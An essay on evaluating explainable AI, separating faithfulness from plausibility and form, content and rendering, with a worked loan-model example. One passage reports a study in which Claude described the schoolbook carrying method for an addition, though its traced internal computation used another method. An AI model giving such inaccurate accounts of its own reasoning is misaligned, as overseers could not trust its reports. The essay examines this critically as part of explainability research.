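# Form and content in the evaluation of explainable AI

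## Explanation methods and how they are judged

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field in which researchers try to show people how an AI model works or why it produced a particular output. An explanation has a form, roughly the kind of statement it makes, and a content, roughly what it tells the reader about the model. People can judge an explanation by either, and studies do not always distinguish between the two.

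Explanation methods aim to explain predictive models. A predictive model is a function, usually learned from data, that takes an input and returns an output, called a prediction even when it isn't a forecast. For example, a bank's model takes facts about an applicant and returns a loan decision, and a hospital's model takes a scan and returns a diagnosis. The separate items of the input, such as income, debt or the brightness of one pixel, are called features.

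A large model contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and reading them would hardly help a person understand why a loan was refused. An explanation method is a procedure that takes the model, often together with one input, and produces something a person can read. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of "the reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" of a model in terms people can understand. The definition is deliberately broad. Reasoning is how the model gets from a particular input to its output, functioning is how the model works internally, and behavior is the pattern of outputs that anyone can observe without examining the internals. An explanation can describe a model's behavior accurately but be wrong about its reasoning.

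Local explanations account for a single prediction, such as one person's refusal, while global explanations describe the model as a whole. Most methods are post hoc, which means they are applied after the model is trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern systems, including large language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that calling a model readable is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that gives some input words more weight than others. Researchers had treated those weights as an explanation in their own right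 until later work cast doubt on this.

Methods also differ in the form of explanation they give. Feature scores give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Examples show other cases that are relevant to the one being explained. Rules state conditions under which the model gives a certain output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts most of the literature into three families similar to these. Two other forms are also common. A counterfactual is a slightly changed input for which the model gives a different output, and free text is an explanation in ordinary prose.

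### A loan model in eight cases

The differences are easier to see in a model small enough to print in full. A lender's model might have three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant's income is steady, whether their debt is low, and whether their repayment record is clean. It approves a loan if and only if income is steady and either debt is low or the repayment record is clean. The model therefore approves three of the eight possible combinations of inputs.

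| Case | Income | Debt | Repayment record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steady | low | clean | approve |
| 2 | steady | low | flawed | approve |
| 3 | steady | high | clean | approve |
| 4 | steady | high | flawed | refuse |
| 5 | unsteady | low | clean | refuse |
| 6 | unsteady | low | flawed | refuse |
| 7 | unsteady | high | clean | refuse |
| 8 | unsteady | high | flawed | refuse |

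The applicant is case 4, with steady income, high debt and a flawed record, and the model refuses the loan. Here is one explanation of that refusal in each form:

- Feature scores: income +5/24, debt −7/24, repayment record −7/24, where a plus sign means a push towards approval and the comparison is with the average over all eight cases.
- Example: the model also refused an applicant with unsteady income, high debt and a flawed record.
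- Rule: if debt is high and the repayment record is flawed, the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: with low debt, and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved.
- Free text: "We refused your application because your debts are high and your repayment record has flaws."

All five explanations are true of this model, but an applicant would draw different conclusions from them. According to the scores, steady income helped. The rule omits income because high debt and a flawed record lead to refusal at any income. Only the counterfactual describes a change that would have been enough to get the loan.

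In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. Whoever runs such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard. The court said that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may well be appropriate, which is close to asking for a counterfactual.

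The Court of Justice of the European Union wants a description that matches what the system did and that the customer can follow. But a reader can follow an explanation easily, and believe it, even when it is wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model does or how it decides. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by similarity to explanations that people gave. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many papers conflated faithfulness and plausibility or did not say which one they were testing. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, correctness or truthfulness. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) compares eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and reports that papers use one name for different measurements and several names for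 the same property.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the computation it describes. The AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Claude correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a trace of the model's internal computation that shows a quite different method. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95.

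Claude's account of how it reached 95 is wrong, but nobody who read it on its own would object. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, it yields 95, and most people would say they add that way. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without such hints. Even on short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. An untraced carrying step is therefore not strictly excluded, though the traced paths already account for the answer.

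Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd. Suppose the lender's model had learned from corrupted data to refuse people with clean repayment records. A faithful explanation would report that, but a reader who saw only the explanation could not tell whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. Nauta and colleagues draw this difficulty from several earlier papers. To resolve it, someone has to test the explanation against the model.

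### What researchers have checked

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted such tests into three kinds by how much they involve people. In the first, experts use the explanations in the real task; for example, loan officers use them to decide on real applications. In the second, lay people use them in a simplified version of the task. In the third, a computer calculates a proxy for quality without human participants. One common calculation deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output changes. Many papers have used none of these tests and have only shown a few explanations that look sensible.

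Nauta and colleagues reviewed the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some form of quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies recruited domain experts, or about one in twenty papers overall. The share of papers relying on anecdote alone declined over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Of the papers that measured something, 73 measured only one of the twelve qualities that the survey distinguishes, often plausibility, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs.

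Those figures describe the field before large language models became its main focus. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes/no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. The share with user studies was higher at a computer vision conference (19%) and a language processing conference (20%) in 2025. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The sample was small, but this agreement is reassuring for such simple questions.

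In both counts, user studies are in the minority. Gipiškis and Kurasova likewise report that evaluation relies heavily on calculations that don't involve people. The difference between 22% and 11% is not enough to establish a decline, because the later count covers three conferences instead of twelve and records what papers claim. About a fifth of its papers also study the internal mechanisms of models, often for scientific understanding, and may have no user to recruit.

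In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) confirmed a human evaluation in 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 explainability papers in the Scopus database. Their search for human studies covered titles, abstracts and keywords at most, so it missed any paper that mentions its user study only in the body, and 0.7% is best read as a minimum. They reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. Perhaps more telling, 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one.

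People who use these methods check them in much the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had verified the explanations in a recent project. Of the respondents, who could give several answers, 44% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 35% had used quantitative metrics and 12% had run user studies. Nearly a quarter had not checked at all, and most of those assumed that the explanations were correct because they fitted expectations. Yet agreement with an expert is evidence only that an explanation is plausible, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have passed such a check.

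### Rules against scores

A user study can have the same difficulty, depending on what it varies. In a hypothetical experiment on the loan model, half the participants see the three feature scores as a bar chart, and the other half read the rule as a sentence. The experimenter then asks everyone whether the model takes income into account. The scores group does better, since its chart has a bar for income and the rule never mentions income. But the groups received different kinds of statement, different information and different displays. The result alone doesn't show which difference was responsible, so it isn't evidence that feature scores are better than rules.

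Published comparisons of explanation methods can mix differences in form with differences in content. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares how interpretable rules and weights are for lay users. Its weights come from a linear regression and its rules from a decision tree, both surrogates (simpler models that imitate the original). According to the paper, weights show users which attributes have more influence but not how to change a decision, while rules give the thresholds at which the result changes. Users who do better with rules may find if-then statements easier to follow, or they may be using thresholds that users given weights never saw. The two surrogates could also differ in faithfulness, meaning how well they imitate the original model.

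Two explanation methods sometimes differ in little but their display. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, looked at rules and decision trees, and many noticed that both gave "basically the same information", once as text and once as a diagram. A preference for one over the other would therefore reflect people's views of text and diagrams more than their views of rules.

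*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared example-based, feature-based, rule-based and counterfactual explanations among people judging loan applications. Participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones (p = .0152), but their comments on the rules complicate any ranking of the forms. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve said they were hard to understand because the "reasoning" behind them was missing. That complaint is about missing content, so redrawing the same rules as a chart would not have addressed it.

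## Form, content and rendering defined

Two explanations of the same decision can differ in four ways. They may answer different questions, such as why a lender refused a loan or what the applicant could do about it. They may differ in form (the kind of statement they make) or in content (what they say about the model). Or they may differ only in rendering (how a given form and content are presented to the reader, for instance as a bar chart, table, sentence or speech).

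*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) reports that similar separations are becoming more common in the field, although researchers still tend to treat an explanation system as indivisible. The paper recommends testing the parts both separately and together. This requires a way to tell them apart, and content is the hardest of the four to define.

### Content as what an explanation rules out

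Suppose a reader knows only that the lender's model has three yes/no inputs and two possible decisions. The model could approve or refuse each of the eight cases, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible models. Learning more about the model rules some of these out, and the content of an explanation is the set of models that it rules out.

The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap defined the content of a sentence in much the same way. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, the content of a sentence s is

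Cont(s) = {x ∈ W : x ⊢ ¬s}

where W is the set of all possible worlds and x ⊢ ¬s means that s is false in world x. In the loan example, the 256 models play the part of the possible worlds.

| What the reader learns | Cases it settles | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 256 |
| The refusal | 4 refused | 128 |
| The refusal and the rule (high debt and a flawed record lead to refusal) | 4 and 8 refused | 64 |
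| The refusal and the example (an applicant with unsteady income, high debt and a flawed record) | 4 and 8 refused | 64 |
| The refusal and the counterfactual (with low debt, approved) | 4 refused, 2 approved | 64 |
| All eight decisions | all | 1 |

The refusal determines the outcome in case 4 and leaves seven cases open, so 2^7 = 128 models remain. The rule covers every applicant with high debt and a flawed record, which means cases 4 and 8, so 64 models remain. This count assumes only that the rule's two conditions together are enough for a refusal. A reader who also assumed that neither condition was enough without the other would rule out more models. The counterfactual determines the outcome in case 2, and together with the refusal it also leaves 64 models.

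The rule and the counterfactual leave different sets of 64 models, with only 32 models in common. The reader learns what happens to applicants with unsteady income from the rule and what happens to applicants with low debt from the counterfactual, but neither explanation covers both groups. If all 256 models are equally likely at the start, the rule and the counterfactual each give the reader two bits of information, because either one cuts the possibilities to a quarter. But only the counterfactual helps an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan. Bar-Hillel and Carnap distinguished the amount of information in a sentence, which depends on how likely the sentence was to be true, from its content, which depends on which worlds it excludes.

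How much a reader learns also depends on what the reader already believed. Most people would assume that a steadier income, lower debt or a cleaner record never turns an approval into a refusal. Only 20 of the 256 models fit this assumption, and 14 of them refuse case 4. A reader who makes this assumption learns nothing from the rule beyond the refusal itself, because a lender that turned down someone with steady income would also turn down the same person with unsteady income. The counterfactual still narrows the 14 models to 8.

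An explanation can have plenty of content and still be false. Combined with the refusal, the statement "with unsteady income, the model would have approved" leaves 64 possible models, but the lender's actual model isn't one of them. An explanation is faithful to a model's behavior when it doesn't rule out the actual model.

The count is limited to behavior, so two programs that make the same eight decisions by different steps count as one model. Applying the definition to Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 would require a set of possibilities that contains different methods of adding, and nobody has a complete list of those. The content of such an account is still whatever it rules out, but no one can count what that includes.

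### Changing one thing at a time

If the four things are really distinct, it should be possible to change each of them while the other three stay fixed.

Rendering is the easiest of the three to define. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of a designer presenting values from SHAP, a common method for calculating feature scores, as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. The refused applicant's three scores could be presented in any of these ways. Only the rendering has changed if a reader could rebuild each version from the others. A bar chart without a numbered axis fails this test because it shows that the scores for debt and repayment record are equal, but not that each is 7/24.

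A change of layout can also add content. In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, participants saw each rule as a table with one row per condition, plus columns for the rule's precision (how often it holds when its conditions are met) and coverage (how many cases it applies to). Putting the conditions in rows changes the rendering, while the two extra columns add information that isn't in the rule itself.

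Replacing "with low debt, the model would have approved" with "with a clean repayment record, the model would have approved" changes only the content. Both are true, single-sentence counterfactuals that answer what would have changed the decision, but one settles case 2 and the other settles case 3.

Changing only the form is harder, because the new statement must rule out exactly the same models. The rule and the example in the loan case do this. Suppose the applicant asks whether her income made any difference. The lender could reply that the model refuses anyone with high debt and a flawed record, or that it also refuses an otherwise identical applicant with unsteady income. Both replies answer the question, and each, combined with her own refusal, leaves the same 64 models. They match because the rule covers only two cases, one of which is her own. To match the rule that unsteady income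 leads to refusal, which covers cases 5 to 8, the lender would need four examples.

Finally, the same explanation, word for word, can answer different questions, and how well it answers depends on the question. "With low debt, the model would have approved" answers both "Why was I refused?" and "What can I do about it?" *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, gives the example of a bank customer who learns that a different number of active loans, or a different age, would have changed a decision. Both counterfactuals explain the decision, but only the one about loans works as advice, because the customer can pay off a loan but cannot change their age.

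Some researchers classify explanations only by the question they answer. According to *EUCA*, Brian Lim and Anind Dey surveyed people's questions about context-aware systems in 2009, and later work built on their list, which includes why, why not, what if and how to. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme that treats the question as the goal of an explanation and lists presentation format separately. Such a list is useful for finding out what people want to know, but it doesn't specify what form the answer should take, since a rule, an example or a sentence of free text can all answer a "why" question.

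### The same information with different work for the reader

Even when a rule and an example have the same content, it matters which one the applicant gets. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains why. It calls two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if the inferences that are quick and easy to draw from one are quick and easy to draw from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph can contain the same set of points, but people spot a peak or a sudden jump at once on the graph and usually don't in the table.

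Larkin and Simon divided the reader's work into searching for the relevant items, recognizing them, and drawing inferences from them. In a list of sentences, the items a reader needs to combine may be far apart, while a diagram often puts them side by side. A diagram can also make explicit what a text only implies. A sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines doesn't mention the eight angles that result, but anyone who draws the lines can see the angles. Once the reader had found and recognized the right items, the choice of representation made much less difference to inference.

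The same effect appears on a small scale in the lender's model. The table of eight cases in the previous section is informationally equivalent to the sentence "approve if and only if income is steady and either debt is low or the repayment record is clean", because each is consistent with exactly one model. Readers will find out faster from the sentence whether anyone with unsteady income can get a loan, but will probably prefer the table if they want to know how many of the eight combinations succeed.

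The same goes for the rule and the example that leave the same 64 models. The rule doesn't mention income, so the applicant can see fairly directly that income made no difference to her refusal. With the example, she has to notice that the other applicant differs from her only in income and then draw the conclusion herself. She may well think the example is only about the other applicant.

How easy an inference is depends on the reader as well as on how the information is presented. Larkin and Simon noted that physics professors complain about students who refuse to draw diagrams, and suggested that a diagram is largely useless to students who haven't learned to make inferences from it. So it makes little sense to call bar charts easier than sentences without saying for whom and for which inference. In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, Waszek (2022) traces the idea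 to a 1970s debate in psychology about whether the mind contains image-like representations.

Larkin and Simon's distinction separates content from everything else, but it doesn't separate form from rendering, since a change in either can make an inference easier. A change affects only the rendering if it keeps every individual statement, as when a designer turns a table of feature scores into a bar chart and each score becomes one bar. It affects the form if it replaces the statements but leaves the conclusions a reader could draw the same, as when the lender swaps the rule for the example.

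### Where researchers draw the lines

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) relies on the distinction between form and content to argue against judging AI explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. The paper defines this resemblance as similarity in content between two explanations of the same form.

In the EUCA study, *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) define an explanation form more fully, as "the abstracted structure of explanatory reasoning information" that an algorithm generates. They set aside how the algorithm works, the content of a particular explanation and how a designer draws it. Several algorithms can therefore generate the same form, and designers can draw it in several ways. For example, feature attribution, which gives each feature a score, can appear as a bar chart or as a saliency map that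 highlights the important regions of an image.

They list twelve forms in four groups:

- Features: attribution, shape (how the output varies with one feature) and interaction (how it varies with two or more features together).
- Examples: similar cases, typical cases and counterfactual cases.
- Rules: decision rules and decision trees.
- Supplementary information: the input, the output, the model's performance and the dataset.

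The researchers built the list by reviewing existing techniques and leaving out any that required technical knowledge, such as pictures of what artificial neurons respond to. The list therefore covers forms for lay users, not everything an explanation could be. The output alone halved the number of possible loan models, so the fourth group has a place on the list even though an output hardly explains itself.

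Subhash and colleagues define an explanation as the information that passes from the model to the user, which is close to content as defined here. Their three families depend largely on what the user can do with that information. Example-based explanations select representative samples from the dataset. Function-based explanations, such as a small decision tree that imitates the original model, let the user work out a prediction for a new input, which feature attributions don't allow by themselves. Two bar charts can therefore look alike and still belong to different families. One might show the weights of a simple linear model (with its starting value), from which the user can calculate the model's output for the next applicant, while the other shows only one applicant's feature scores, which aren't enough for that calculation.

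A different scheme comes from research on user studies. Tim Miller, who brought social science into explainable AI, described explanation as a cognitive process that selects causes, a product, and a social process that passes knowledge on. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) started from his account and split the product into abstraction and format, because some measurements work for only one format. For example, BLEU, a measure of translation quality, can score a text but not a picture.

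The resulting four elements are generation, abstraction, format and communication. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) applied them to 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They define abstraction as the content of the explanation, but they label it as example-based, feature importance, counterfactual, data-centric or rule-based, and nearly all of these labels name forms. This matters because 58 of the 82 studies used feature importance, and two of those could show doctors contradictory scores for the same patient and model yet receive the same abstraction label.

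| Source | Term for form | Term for rendering | Place of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, *Invisible Users* | explanation form | visual representation | among examples |
| *Explainability Fact Sheets* | explanation family | explanatory medium | among contrasts and differences |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, healthcare review | abstraction | format | a type of their own |

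Other lists mix form and rendering. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), a study with dairy farmers and software providers, drew four formats from a 2021 classification by Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo: textual, rule-based, global and local. A sentence reporting that one cow's readings fall outside the healthy range could count as textual, rule-based and local at once.

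The word "modality" is similarly ambiguous. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* uses it to mean rendering, as in the SHAP example. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the "explanation modalities" are language explanations, feature-importance maps and decision trees, which differ in form as well as rendering. The 30 participants in that study ranked language highest, but this doesn't show whether they liked the prose itself or the information in it. Zhang and colleagues also describe a taxonomy in which modality means whether an explanation is static or interactive.

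An interactive control can change either the rendering or the content. A button that hides some of the feature scores changes the rendering. A slider that lets the applicant lower her debt and see the model's new decision gives her new content each time she moves it.

### Counterfactuals, captions and trees

Researchers disagree most visibly about how to classify counterfactuals. *Comparables XAI* (2026) counts hypothetical counterfactuals among example-based explanations, as the EUCA study does, while the healthcare review gives them their own category. The loan study tested counterfactuals as a separate condition but presented them like its examples. Counterfactuals fit Subhash and colleagues' definition of example-based explanations badly, because a hypothetical applicant created by altering another applicant's details isn't a sample from the dataset.

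The counterfactual "With low debt and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved" is an example in terms of the models it excludes, because it settles only case 2. The rule "if income is steady and debt is low, the model approves" settles cases 1 and 2. Combined with the refusal, the counterfactual leaves 64 models and the rule leaves 32.

But people who offer a counterfactual often claim that it is the smallest change that would have worked, which an ordinary example doesn't imply. Suppose a different lender's model uses the exact amount of debt and refuses an applicant who owes €12,000. If the explanation gives €8,000 as the nearest amount at which the model would have approved the applicant, it implies a refusal at every amount in between, which is more like a rule. Because this kind of counterfactual combines a single case with a claim about all the nearer ones, it makes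 sense to treat it as a separate form.

A heat map with a caption is harder to classify. *Explainability Fact Sheets* treats a plot with a caption as a mixture of media. Jin, Li and Hamarneh imagine a model that tells bees from flies in photographs and explains its decision by highlighting a region. The highlighting shows where the important features are, but the reader still has to work out what they are and why they point to a bee. In their illustration, adding text that describes the highlighted features makes the explanation easier to understand, which they attribute to the greater expressive power of the new form.

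The caption determines whether the form has changed. If it only names the highlighted region, such as "the head", it repeats what the picture shows, and only the rendering changes. If it reads "short antennae", it adds content, because it rules out models that responded to the color of the same region. If it reads "insects with short antennae are flies", it adds a rule. In the last two cases the reader has more information, so any gain in understanding could come from the content as much as from the form.

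A decision tree drawn as a diagram is a simpler matter, at least at first. The EUCA study lists decision trees and decision rules as separate forms, and its participants found rules simple but trees difficult to interpret. The lender's model can be a tree that checks income first, then debt, then the repayment record. Each path through it gives one rule:

- If income is unsteady, refuse.
- If income is steady and debt is low, approve.
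- If income is steady, debt is high and the repayment record is clean, approve.
- If income is steady, debt is high and the repayment record is flawed, refuse.

These four rules settle all eight cases, as the drawing does, and each path in the drawing corresponds to one rule. By the tests above, the drawing and the list are two renderings of one form, so the participants' difficulty with trees is a difficulty with the drawing. However, if the reader takes the tree as an account of the steps the model follows, the order of the checks is part of the content. A shuffled list of rules loses that order, though a nested list would keep it.

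### Whether form and content can come apart

A skeptic could object that these distinctions separate things that belong together, since the choice of form already limits what an explanation can convey. A single example, for instance, covers only one case, however well chosen. *Explainability Fact Sheets* makes a similar point about rendering, noting that the choice of medium may limit an explanation's expressive power because a plot can show only three dimensions, or four if it is animated.

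Form and content remain distinct despite these limits. To claim that one example can't convey what the rule about unsteady income conveys, the skeptic has to say what the content is (refusals in cases 5 to 8) without referring to either form, and then check which forms can express it. The skeptic therefore relies on the distinction that the objection is supposed to undermine. The objection would succeed only if no two forms ever shared a content, but the rule and the example that leave the same 64 models do share one.

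The objection does show that some combinations of form and content are impossible. Much of what a rule can express has no counterpart in a single example. This makes it hard in practice to compare forms fairly. An experimenter who compares the rule about unsteady income with examples that have the same content has to show one group a single sentence and the other group four applicants, so the second group has more to read.

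## What features, examples and rules can each say

A single rule about unsteady income can have the same content as four examples, but a rule and an example are true under different conditions. A rule is false if the model's decision contradicts it in any case it covers, while an example is false only if the model didn't treat that one applicant as described. Feature scores are averages, so they are true or false only relative to the cases averaged. These differences determine what the refused applicant, who has steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record, can learn from each form.

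### Rules and counterfactuals

A rule is true if the model gives the stated output for every input that meets the rule's conditions. Many rules can cover one decision, and the most useful is usually a sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of the input's values that fixes the prediction whatever the other values are. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call this an abductive explanation. In their definition, a set X of features is sufficient for the model f to give its output at the input v if

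for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of X passes the same test.

The applicant has only three values, so it is easy to check every set. Steady income isn't sufficient for refusal, because the model approves cases 1, 2 and 3. High debt isn't sufficient because the model approves case 3, and a flawed record isn't sufficient because it approves case 2. Adding steady income to either one doesn't make it sufficient, since the applicants in cases 2 and 3 have steady income too. Only cases 4 and 8 have both high debt and a flawed record, and the model refuses both, so that pair is sufficient. All three values together are also sufficient, but income can be dropped from that set. High debt with a flawed record is therefore the only sufficient reason for the refusal.

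The content of this rule depends on how much the lender means by it. Of the 256 possible models, 64 fit the bare rule and the refusal. If the lender adds that neither condition is enough alone, the model must approve someone with high debt and someone with a flawed record, which leaves 36 models. If the lender also says that there is no other sufficient reason, the model must approve cases 2 and 3, which leaves 16. An applicant who reads "we refused you because of your high debt and flawed record" has to guess which of these claims the lender is making.

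A rule also leaves out what happens when its conditions don't hold. The applicant may conclude that anyone with low debt would get the loan. She would get it if her debt were low, but an applicant with low debt and unsteady income would still be refused.

A counterfactual requires much less: the model only has to give a different output for one changed input. With low debt the applicant would be case 2, and with a clean record she would be case 3, both of which the model approves. With unsteady income she would be case 8, which it refuses. The smallest changes that would have led to approval are therefore low debt alone and a clean record alone. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) described sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and counterfactuals as answers to "Why not?".

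Both counterfactuals hold only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant pays off her debt but gives up her salaried job to freelance, she becomes case 6 and the model refuses her again. She can't learn this from "with low debt, the model would have approved", because a counterfactual doesn't identify which unchanged values the approval depends on. She also has to work out for herself whether the change is possible.

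### Feature scores and their baselines

The most common feature scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In explainable AI, the players are the features and the proceeds are the model's output. For n features, which make up the set N, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

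Here S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary over the baseline. The second bracket is the change in that average when the applicant's value for feature i is added. The first bracket is a weight, which with three features is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. Weighting the changes this way gives the same result as averaging them over the six orders in which someone could learn the applicant's three feature values.

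Suppose the baseline is all eight cases, equally likely, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The averages are:

| What is known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 |
| Steady income | 3/4 |
| High debt | 1/4 |
| Flawed record | 1/4 |
| Steady income, high debt | 1/2 |
| Steady income, flawed record | 1/2 |
| High debt, flawed record | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

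Steady income raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4 if nothing else is known, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if either debt or record is known. It makes no difference once both are known. The scores are therefore:

- Income: 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = +5/24
- Debt: 1/3 × (−1/8) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1/2) = −7/24
- Repayment record: −7/24, because the model treats record and debt alike.

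They add up to −3/8, the gap between this refusal (0) and the average output (3/8).

A lender could just as well compare the applicant with someone who has steady income, low debt and a clean record. Now v(S) is the model's output for this ideal applicant with the refused applicant's values for the features in S. Both applicants have steady income, so income scores 0. The model still approves the ideal applicant if she has only high debt or only a flawed record, but refuses her if she has both. Debt and record share the drop in output equally, so each scores −1/2.

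Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and list a vector of zeros as a common choice. If the lender codes each merit as 1 and its absence as 0, that vector represents an applicant with no merits. The model also refuses this applicant, and all three scores are 0.

| Baseline | Question | Income | Debt | Record | Models left |
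|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | Why did she do worse than average? | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | 1 |
| All three merits | Why did she do worse than an ideal applicant? | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 32 |
| No merits | Why did she do no better than someone with no merits? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The form, the model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the content differs because the question does. The last column counts the models that fit both the scores and the refusal, for a reader who knows the baseline. When the baseline is no merits, the scores leave the same 64 models as the rule that high debt and a flawed record lead to refusal. A list of scores is incomplete without a baseline, just as a distance doesn't give a location without a starting point.

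One of the 32 models that fit the scores 0, −1/2, −1/2 is that of a stricter lender who demands all three merits. With that lender, lowering her debt alone would not get the applicant her loan. She therefore can't tell from these scores whether one improvement is enough or whether she needs both.

The scores for all eight cases do settle this, since only the lender's actual model fits them, but she would have to calculate the scores of other possible models to find that out. Even then, three numbers can't always identify a model. For example, a model that approves only cases 2, 3 and 8 and a model that approves only cases 1, 6 and 7 both give this applicant −1/8 for every feature.

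Another hidden choice, besides the baseline, is whether v(S) varies the missing features independently of the known ones or only in combinations that occur among real applicants. Sarpong and Commey call these the interventional and conditional versions. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as they are when all eight cases are equally likely, but otherwise they generally give different scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of feature attribution makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

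### Similar cases, prototypes and influential examples

An example is true if the model gave the stated output for the stated case. This is easy to satisfy, but using the example to infer the model's output for a new case is harder. *Comparables XAI* describes the usual reasoning, which is that similar cases should have similar outputs, so a reader can estimate the output for a new case by averaging its neighbors' outputs, with closer neighbors weighted more heavily.

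Three of the lender's cases differ from the refused applicant in exactly one input. The model approves case 2 (low debt) and case 3 (clean record) and refuses case 8 (unsteady income). All three are equally close to her, so the average is 2/3, and a reader who takes a majority vote wrongly predicts approval. The examples are all true, but the reader mistakenly assumes that the model's output changes little between neighbors. That assumption is weakest for applicants who narrowly miss approval, who may well be the ones who most want an explanation.

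*Comparables XAI* remedies this by tracing a path from the comparison case to the case being explained, changing one attribute at a time and giving the model's estimated output at each step. On a path from case 1, the ideal applicant, if debt changes first, the model still approves and refuses only when the record changes, so the record seems responsible. If the record changes first, debt seems responsible. A single path gives only one of these accounts. The Shapley scores with the ideal applicant as baseline average over both, so debt and record each get −1/2.

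The meaning of an example also depends on why the lender chose it. A similar case resembles the applicant's by some measure, which the reader has to know or guess. A prototype represents a whole group of cases, such as all refusals. Case 8 can serve as either, because it differs from the applicant only in income and is also the refused case that differs least, on average, from the other refused cases. If she takes it as a similar case, she can work out that income made no difference to her refusal. If she takes it as a typical refusal, she may conclude that the lender refused her for the same sort of reason that it refuses people with unsteady incomes.

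An explanation that cites an influential training example is a claim about how the model was trained. It is true if the model would have treated the applicant differently without that example in its training data. Influence functions, an older statistical technique that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning models in 2017, estimate how removing an example would change the model's error, without retraining the model. Two lenders could train models on different records and end up with the same eight decisions. Their influential examples would differ, so nobody could check such an explanation against the table of eight cases.

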